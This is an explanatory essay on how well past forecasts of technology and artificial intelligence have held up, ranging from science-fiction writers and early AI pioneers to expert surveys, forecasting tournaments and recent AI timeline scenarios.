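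Forecasters also seem to predict technology better than its effects. Wise found this in the American predictions he studied, and the Arb data show the same pattern. Excluding unclear cases, the three writers were right on 110 of 216 predictions about what technology would be able to do (51%), but on only 61 of 173 about how it would interact with the economy or culture (35%). Each of the three did better on the technology. This matters for forecasts of adoption, which depend on what people do with a machine after it works.

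### Karnofsky and Luu

Holden Karnofsky and Dan Luu looked at records of this kind in the same year, and Karnofsky thought that futurists had done fine while Luu thought they had done badly. Karnofsky was interested in the question because he argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply is that past thinkers were hopeless at predicting the future.

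Karnofsky wanted forecasters who weren't famous for having been right, so he chose the "Big Three" of science fiction, a phrase he half remembered and looked up. Luu instead started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Most of them had made predictions too vague or too distant to score, but Luu gave firm accuracy percentages to three: Kurzweil (7%), Michio Kaku (3%) and Dixon (10%).

Karnofsky and Luu also treat near misses differently. Karnofsky's percentages leave out Arb's middle grade, "ambiguous or near miss", while Luu counts a near miss as a miss. Even counting all 69 predictions with the middle grade as misses would lower the total only from 44% to 37%.

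Luu's stronger objection is that some of the hits aren't predictions. Arb gave full marks to a passage in which Asimov asked whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, a statement that something "may well" happen, and a statement that the effects of pollution would become more apparent. Luu would have excluded all of these, but he accepts that the three writers would still do significantly better on a stricter count than the futurists he graded himself.

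Karnofsky can partly answer this with Arb's difficulty ratings. On the predictions the graders rated hard, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, so neither owed his score to easy ones. *The track record of futurists seems fine* quotes some of the predictions. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got 1 of 17 hard predictions right. He predicted both that medicine would conquer the common cold and that people would still be looking for a cure.

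There is also disagreement about Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind their hundred innovations. They rated a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", or roughly 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on the main list a chance above 83%, and calls them hugely overconfident. If they gave each item a 90% chance and 45% of the items came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

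Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but he sees a hit rate of 40 to 50% on interesting predictions recurring across studies, and thinks that is useful whatever confidence the forecasters expressed. A reader who discounts the confidence can still learn from a list that is nearly half right, at least when the predictions weren't obvious. But in Luu's figures, many well-known futurists fall below that rate.

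Luu attributes the difference to knowledge of the subject. He thinks most futurists had a "cocktail party" understanding of what they wrote about, and that even their correct predictions were often made for the wrong reasons. Dixon correctly predicted that people would back up their files online, but he reasoned that a backup would otherwise take thousands of floppy disks. Tape and larger removable disks were already on sale. Luu contrasts him with the programmer Steve Yegge and with Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who predicted in memos that the web browser would become a platform for other software.

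This evidence is weaker than it looks. Luu admits that he chose his successful predictors from memory, and he couldn't score the Microsoft memos because they gave no clear dates. Wise did not select people for success, and he found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the field. Formal expertise is a crude measure of how well someone understands a subject, so Luu may still be right about the best forecasters. But hiring specialists doesn't seem to be enough to get accurate forecasts.

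Karnofsky thinks effort matters more. He believes the three writers were mostly guessing off the cuff, and that people who spend thousands of hours on a question, weigh the counterarguments and practise calibration should do better. Luu replies that a probability adds nothing if the forecaster is guessing at the most important number in the model. Long-range results from careful forecasters would help settle this, but most of their forecasts are too recent to check.

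### Grading by language model

Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, which helps explain why there are so few like it. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* (2025), Jonny Spicer, who works for the forecasting group Sage, proposed grading many more people by having language models do much of the work. He tried the idea on a single newspaper article by Asimov.

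In Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, OpenAI's GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, depending on the run. A later model, o1, was more consistent, finding 12 to 17. In a typical run the software found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had listed and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb had. It missed two about space and two about birth rates. It may have missed the birth-rate predictions because Spicer had asked only for predictions related to technology.

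This is a very small test, and the agreement is partly due to Spicer adjusting his instructions to bring the models' scores closer to Arb's. The models were generally harsher than Arb, and Luu might consider that an improvement. Spicer did not ask them to judge difficulty, which he expected to be harder. Both models are now well out of date, and newer ones would probably be more consistent. But somebody would still have to decide whether "may well" counts as a prediction, and newer models would not save the five person-weeks that Arb spent collecting the texts.

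### Technologies that nobody predicted

All these studies start from written forecasts, so they can't count the inventions that forecasters left out. Kott and Perconti consider this a deeper limitation than the vagueness of old forecasts, and a common one in the field. They argue that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as predicting one that never comes. An army wastes research money when it believes a false forecast, but it may also face enemy weapons that it failed to foresee.

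A hit rate can mislead because it leaves out the technologies a forecaster failed to predict. Suppose that fifty important technologies appear over thirty years. One forecaster names ten technologies and gets eight right, and another names sixty and gets 24 right. The first has a hit rate of 80% but predicted only 16% of the fifty technologies, while the second has a hit rate of 40% but predicted 48% of them. The first forecaster would rank higher in every study in the table, but a general worried about surprises should prefer the second.

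To measure this, a researcher would have to list the technologies that mattered in 2020 and search the forecasts of the 1990s for each one. Kott and Perconti recommend such work. Grading would raise its own problems, because the researcher would draw up the list with hindsight and would have to decide what counts as a match. In 1964, for example, Clarke wrote that communications satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb marked this as correct, but mobile phones mostly do it through masts on the ground, so a strict researcher could say that Clarke predicted the use but not the technology.

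Forecasters may not be to blame for some omissions. The physicist Gerard O'Neill, another of the futurists on Luu's list, thought it would have been unreasonable to expect anyone to predict radio. But he argued that people could have predicted the car before anyone had invented the petrol engine, since steam would also have worked.

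## Early predictions about thinking machines

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). In it, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, which people have used ever since as examples of how wrong experts can be about machines.

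The best-known early prediction about thinking machines is Simon and Newell's claim that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it". IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997, about thirty years later than predicted (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). The match was not for an official title, but Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, was willing to count it as fulfilling the prediction.

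Simon and Newell also expected a computer to "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". W. R. Ashby, a leading authority at the time, thought one program had come close with a proof about isosceles triangles, which he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. But the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that Pappus had announced the same proof around AD 300. Sullivan's best candidate dates from 1996, when software at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, which had puzzled mathematicians for more than sixty years. A person had posed the problem, so the program proved the theorem but didn't discover it. Even if that counts, it came 29 years later than predicted.

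The prediction about music is harder to grade. Simon and Newell predicted that critics would accept a computer's music as "possessing considerable aesthetic value", but they didn't specify how many critics or how much value. They also said that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music that a competent judge found aesthetically interesting, so by a lenient standard the prediction was nearly true when they made it. Forty years later, Sullivan couldn't think of any music that fit the prediction and asked the other members of his mailing list for an example.

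The fourth prediction was that psychologists would come to express most theories as computer programs or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Conversable Economist ends the quotation at "qualitative statements". That version could hardly fail, because a great many psychological theories are qualitative statements. Sullivan found the full version difficult to assess. He considered computer models of thought influential by 1997, but that is well short of most theories taking the predicted form.

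None of the four predictions had clearly come true by November 1967. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon where he had published the one about chess. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He didn't explain how he had graded them. He may have cared more about the direction of progress than the dates, but each prediction includes the words "within ten years".

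### Predictions of general intelligence

Simon also predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Sources often date this prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original texts for a history of AI forecasting, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because Simon went on to describe the jobs that people would keep. Simon expected people to do the work in which machines had the smallest productivity advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This context doesn't soften the forecast much, because people might keep a job that a machine could also do. Simon was predicting that machines would be able to do all human work but would be used for only some of it. He was wrong about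 capability, but his forecast about adoption looks much better, since people still operate excavators.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he went further and wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the prediction failed.

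Minsky probably did not make the boldest prediction attributed to him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and Darrach's article contains enough mistakes to make the denial believable. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey, which could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months by itself. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

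Minsky later recalled that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought success would take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so it isn't good evidence of what he thought in 1970. It seems fairest to judge him on the 1967 statement and ignore the one in *Life*.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made three forecasts about thinking machines, looking between 16 and 24 years ahead. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he thought machines would be taking over the hardest problems of science by 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

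Later forecasters tried to derive a date from computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI scientist David Waltz estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in computers until it reached that level. This method is easier to check than Good's guesses, but it only predicts when the hardware will be ready. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had already written in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, his figure for the neurons in a brain, nobody would know how to connect them. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) similarly object in *How We're Predicting AI* that extrapolating computing power can predict when AI will arrive only if AI needs no new insights, and that forecasters often don't show this.

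In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though unlikely, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than that computer but had nothing like human intelligence.

### Predictions of what machines would not do

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to Simon and Newell's forecasts within months. In his *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* he joked that anyone who wants honour as a prophet in his own time should follow the rule "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) lists his charges that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Bellman was right that they were incorrect, at least about the ten-year deadline.

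Dreyfus divided intelligent activities into four areas and argued that digital computers could handle only two of them. He put chess and Go in an area that he thought computers could manage only to a small extent. These games have too many possible moves for a machine to examine them all, and he believed that people cope by using an overall sense of the position that no digital computer could have. He thought significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". As evidence, he cited a ten-year-old novice's win against Newell and Simon's chess program in 1960, and he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

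In 1967 Dreyfus lost to a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher there, arranged the game and describes it with relish in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). A newsletter printed the moves, with Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus replied indignantly that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

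That is a reasonable defence of the remark, but Dreyfus had also written that the boundary of what computers could do was near. Papert argued that Greenblatt's program, which played creditable tournament chess, was a problem for Dreyfus whether or not it was a significant development. If it was, Dreyfus was wrong about chess and his way of locating the boundary was unreliable. If it wasn't, the boundary lay beyond what most people can do, so researchers who hoped to match ordinary human ability weren't deluding themselves.

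Later assessments of Dreyfus have been more favorable. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call his work "very prescient". Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He takes "digital computer" in Dreyfus's paper to mean one programmed with the techniques of the time.

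Dreyfus was right that the methods of 1965 would not be enough, but wrong that better ones would need a different kind of computer. In a passage that Papert quotes, he says that intelligent behaviour is impossible for the digital computer, the only all-purpose kind that anyone knew how to design. But Deep Blue was a digital computer, and so are the machines that run modern neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, already rated such systems above people at game playing, translation and pattern recognition, three of the four fields in which Dreyfus had seen stagnation.

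Go is a clearer example of too much doubt, because the forecast had a date. Around 2014, experts expected it to take about another decade for a program to beat the best players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, about eight years earlier than they had expected.

Sceptics' errors are easier to overlook than optimists', partly because sceptics seldom give dates. Dreyfus could propose that AI researchers meet in November 1967 to compare Simon's predictions with reality, but nobody could set a date for checking his own claim about digital computers. Critics also tend to notice only one kind of mistake. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the triangle program, recalled that most people in 1957 had thought it would not exist by 1960. He added that hardly any expert now doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Dreyfus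 quotes both statements and calls the second a striking failure, but he doesn't mention the sceptics whom Gelernter's program had proved wrong.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala used a much larger collection of predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the middle of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He sometimes had to use his judgement, because "within thirty years" could mean a range or a final date.

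Experts made 62 of the 95 predictions, and 21 of those (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts (39%). All three of Good's forecasts fall in the same range. The experts often disagreed with one another by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped.

Forecasts from 1960 and 1990 that both put thinking machines twenty years away can't both be right. The clustering of forecasts around this horizon is therefore a bad sign for them as a group, though any one of them could still be correct. A forecast made in 2011 with a similar horizon, of 16 to 25 years, falls due between 2027 and 2036.

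Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 failed predictions, whose dates had already passed. Their horizons were similar to those of the other predictions, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a hint that newer forecasts might have the same biases. This evidence is weak because there are only 15 cases, and because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if it gave an earlier date. The comparison therefore leaves out the most cautious forecasters, such as anyone who predicted in 1970 that AI would arrive in 2100. For the same reason, every failure in the group was too optimistic.

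Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named in 2007 after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the author Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen in that window.

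The result counts against the law as Kelly stated it. People sometimes use the name for the looser claim that forecasters expect AI within their lifetimes. Minsky's 1961 statement fits that claim, but the 22% figure doesn't test it.

A bigger problem is that many of the predictions came from a few groups of people. The research group AI Impacts published a version of the collection, and Muehlhauser sorted its 65 forecasts by individuals. He found that 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and 5 from the earliest AI scientists. (He counts 29 others, but 19 would fit both his total and his statement that the three groups make up about 70%.) MIRI had created the website that published most of the interviews, and one of its founders belonged to the futurist circle. If many of the forecasters were reading and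 talking to each other, it is less surprising that experts and non-experts gave similar answers.

### How widespread the early optimism was

Muehlhauser found good evidence for only one wave of overoptimistic predictions about human-level machines, which peaked between 1956 and 1973. The usual account describes a repeating cycle in which AI researchers promise such machines, fail, lose their funding, and then make the same promises again. Even during the 1956–1973 wave, most publications in the field included no forecast of how fast AI would progress. Shannon was cautious, and John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, was openly sceptical. When Minsky offered bets at a 1961 panel on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough.

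The earliest known survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The last group, whose answer meant after 2022, turned out to be right. But the survey came near the end of the early wave of optimism, when some of it had probably faded, so it can't show what researchers believed in 1960.

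The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Companies spent heavily on them, but Muehlhauser found few promises of human-level AI. The collection he examined has only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz, and none had much to do with expert systems. Senior researchers warned against exaggeration and introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel discussion. The evidence is mixed, though. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and Muehlhauser says he studied the decades after the 1960s less thoroughly.

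If he is right, anyone who dismisses a forecast of human-level AI because the field has always overpromised is relying mainly on one episode. That episode is still worrying, because the people who were wrong knew the most about the subject, while Dreyfus, an outsider, did much better. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began, would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, although it was wildly inaccurate.

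Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed the optimists at the time if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. But he admits he can't know how Dreyfus's arguments would have struck him in 1965, because he read them already knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

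## AI forecasts with dates and probabilities, checked against results

The pioneers of artificial intelligence gave dates for thinking machines but almost never probabilities. AI Impacts, a research group that published a collection of their forecasts, has asked working researchers for both dates and probabilities. It ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, but didn't publish the last round until September 2026.

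The AI Impacts survey goes to people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those invited, to the 2023 round. The latest round was smaller. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to the Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). Researchers at the leading AI companies are the most likely to have seen unreleased systems, but AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few of them, since those companies publish less at conferences than they used to.

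The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the answers are forecasts of capability.

### How the surveys produce a date

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two kinds of question, according to its methods *FAQ*. Some people estimate how likely the machines are to exist by given years, while others name the years by which that probability reaches given levels, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing the probability rising over time, and then average the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

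That date can differ from the one a typical respondent would give. If three researchers put the chance of such machines by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50% and the published date would be 2047, although two of the three think the machines will probably arrive later.

The wording of a question affects the forecast much more than averaging does. AI Impacts asks some respondents a different question: when will every occupation be fully automatable? In the 2024 round, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts again chose the respondents for each question at random, so the gap can't come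 from one group being more cautious by temperament. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

Whether a question asks for probabilities or years has a smaller effect. People who give the probability for a given year tend to imply later dates than people who give the year for a given probability. Small probabilities may be even more sensitive to wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages.

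### How the dates moved

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

For six years the first date hardly moved, while the second moved 26 years later. Both then became much earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the survey's finding that respondents now expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner, depending on the question. The 13-year figure comes from a slightly different calculation for 2022, which gives 2060. Respondents also expected 21 of 32 narrower milestones earlier than before.

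AI Impacts had widened its pool from two publication venues to six, but considered the participants similar. It is reasonable to revise a forecast after a surprise, but if fourteen months of news can move a date by 13 years, the earlier date can't have been very firmly grounded.

None of the dates in the table has passed. Researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 at 10% on average, so even an arrival next year would be within the range they allowed for. AI Impacts itself says there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and treats them as rough estimates.

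### Which milestones have come due

The 32 milestones are easier to check. Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 list in early 2023. He judged that the researchers' median answers implied nine milestones would be reached by then, and that ten had been. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Moving all the forecasts substantially earlier or later would have made the score worse.

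The total does not show the large errors in both directions. The 2016 respondents expected a machine to write a good high-school history essay in 2026, but language models could do this by about the end of 2022, roughly three years earlier. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, but no robot had done so when Levermore scored the forecasts.

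Some later dates already look much too late. In 2016, researchers predicted that a machine would write a bestseller in 2049. In 2023, they expected one in about 7 years, around 2030, and a convincing imitation of a new song by a particular artist in about 4 years, according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024).

The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the 2023 estimate for solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, as 27 years, or 2050. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) reports that an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, was announced in September 2026. If the solution holds up, the estimate was about 24 years too late. But an announcement isn't a settled proof,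 and the prize rules require a waiting period after publication.

Most of the milestones have no official judge. A machine might already be able to write a bestseller that no publisher has tried to sell. That would count as reaching the milestone, because the survey's instruction was to think about feasibility, but nobody could verify it.

### Benchmarks and tournaments

Exam-style tests for AI systems avoid this problem because they give numerical scores. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for paid forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict the best scores on four such tests over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025.

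The score in June 2022 was 50.3%, which meant systems had made almost four years of expected progress in less than one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on a third benchmark, which tests whether software can still recognize images that have been altered to mislead it. Steinhardt reported these results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

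The MATH result was announced on the day the question closed. If it had been announced a day later, the forecasters would have looked far more accurate, although the technology would have been the same. When progress comes in jumps, a one-day error in the deadline can affect how accurate a forecast appears as much as the forecast itself does.

The largest test so far, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and superforecasters, who had proven accurate in short-range forecasting contests. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, described the first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.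 By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

Four of the outcomes concerned AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts, and the last outcome is a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading mathematics contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
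|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance a group gave to a result at least as high, or at least as early, as the actual one, these averages should be compared with about 50%, not 100%. The actual result can fall anywhere in a forecaster's range, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both groups averaged well below 50%.

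How strongly these results count against the forecasters depends on how closely the four are related. If they were independent, a perfectly calibrated group would give the outcomes an average probability as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about one time in a thousand, and as low as the experts' 24.6% about one time in 25. But better reasoning in language models probably raised all four results. If they were one result measured four times, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The Olympiad question could also be resolved by 2025 only because success came early, so including it tilts the sample towards surprises. The superforecasters' record on AI is poor on any of these assumptions, but the experts' could be partly bad luck.

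The experts' lead on AI may not reflect better knowledge of it. The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more than the superforecasters did. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two fields had different experts, so the pattern might be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it.

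Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat simple baselines that assumed either no change or a continued trend. A group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change baseline, but not the trend baseline.

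The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, on which both baselines do well. A forecast of no change must have been very inaccurate for the MATH benchmark. The result therefore reflects the mix of questions and gives no reason to assume that AI will stop improving.

The experts may also be unrepresentative. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Another quoted the finding that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common.

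The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would indicate whose long-range forecasts to trust. So far it hasn't, because the most accurate participants were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as the least accurate. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

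### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same kinds of people. Portfolio reports that the public expects less progress than the experts do on 71% of the panel's forecasts. The experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

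The experts disagree so widely that a median alone is a poor summary of their forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, describes their 2025 forecasts of whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. If the Navier–Stokes solution stands, AI will have solved one of the problems fourteen years before that deadline, and the higher forecasts will have been much closer.

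In a 2026 study involving the institute, 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters considered scenarios for 2030. On average, the economists gave "moderate" progress a 47% probability and "rapid" progress 14%, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. In the moderate scenario, AI runs partly autonomous laboratories, writes high-quality novels and finishes complex projects under supervision. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days and can act as a chief executive.

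These scenarios will be harder to grade than forecasts of test scores. AI could write good novels by 2030 but still be unable to run a laboratory, and a judge would have to decide which mattered more. The economists also forecast that the share of American adults working or looking for work would fall from 61.9% to 59.3% in the rapid scenario. That forecast can be checked only if rapid progress happens.

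### Scenarios written year by year

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, took a riskier approach in August 2021. His essay *What 2026 Looks Like* describes AI's progress year by year from 2022, with few probabilities but many specific predictions. He predicted that AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. Meta's program Cicero was already finishing in the top tenth of players in an online league in November 2022, so his date was probably about three years too late. He was too early, or wrong, in predicting that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would reshape politics by the middle of the decade. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes one of his co-authors acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

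Kokotajlo and several others published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and progress becomes explosive. They later graded their own early predictions and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described. At that rate, a development predicted for two years after publication would take about three years.

An outside grader could reasonably weight the parts differently. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors themselves estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted. The whole forecast depends on that speed-up, so the low figure surely matters more than the number of data centres. The leading companies' revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, and one of the authors replied that it had since passed that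 level. Revenue is better evidence that customers want the systems than that the systems can do research.

The scenario was also faster than most of its authors expected. One of them wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's own median for the explosive phase had moved to 2028 before publication, that other members of the team had later medians, and that readers might treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, the authors saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving so quickly and thought slower progress most likely. This makes the scenario harder to refute, but most readers will still remember the year in its title.

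The group's later forecasts give explicit medians, which have moved a lot. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the following spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it slightly earlier again. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. No company is likely to face exactly that choice, so people may disagree about whether even this forecast came true.

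### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept the longest public forecasting record of any prominent sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concluded that the predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall.

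Most of his predictions are "no earlier than" dates, which are easier to get right, and only about ten say that something will happen "by" a certain year. For example, he predicted that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks would arrive no earlier than 2028. This will count as correct if the robot arrives in 2029, in 2090 or never. Such predictions were useful in 2018, when companies were promising earlier dates. But they fail only if progress is faster than he expected, so most cases where it is slower won't count as errors.

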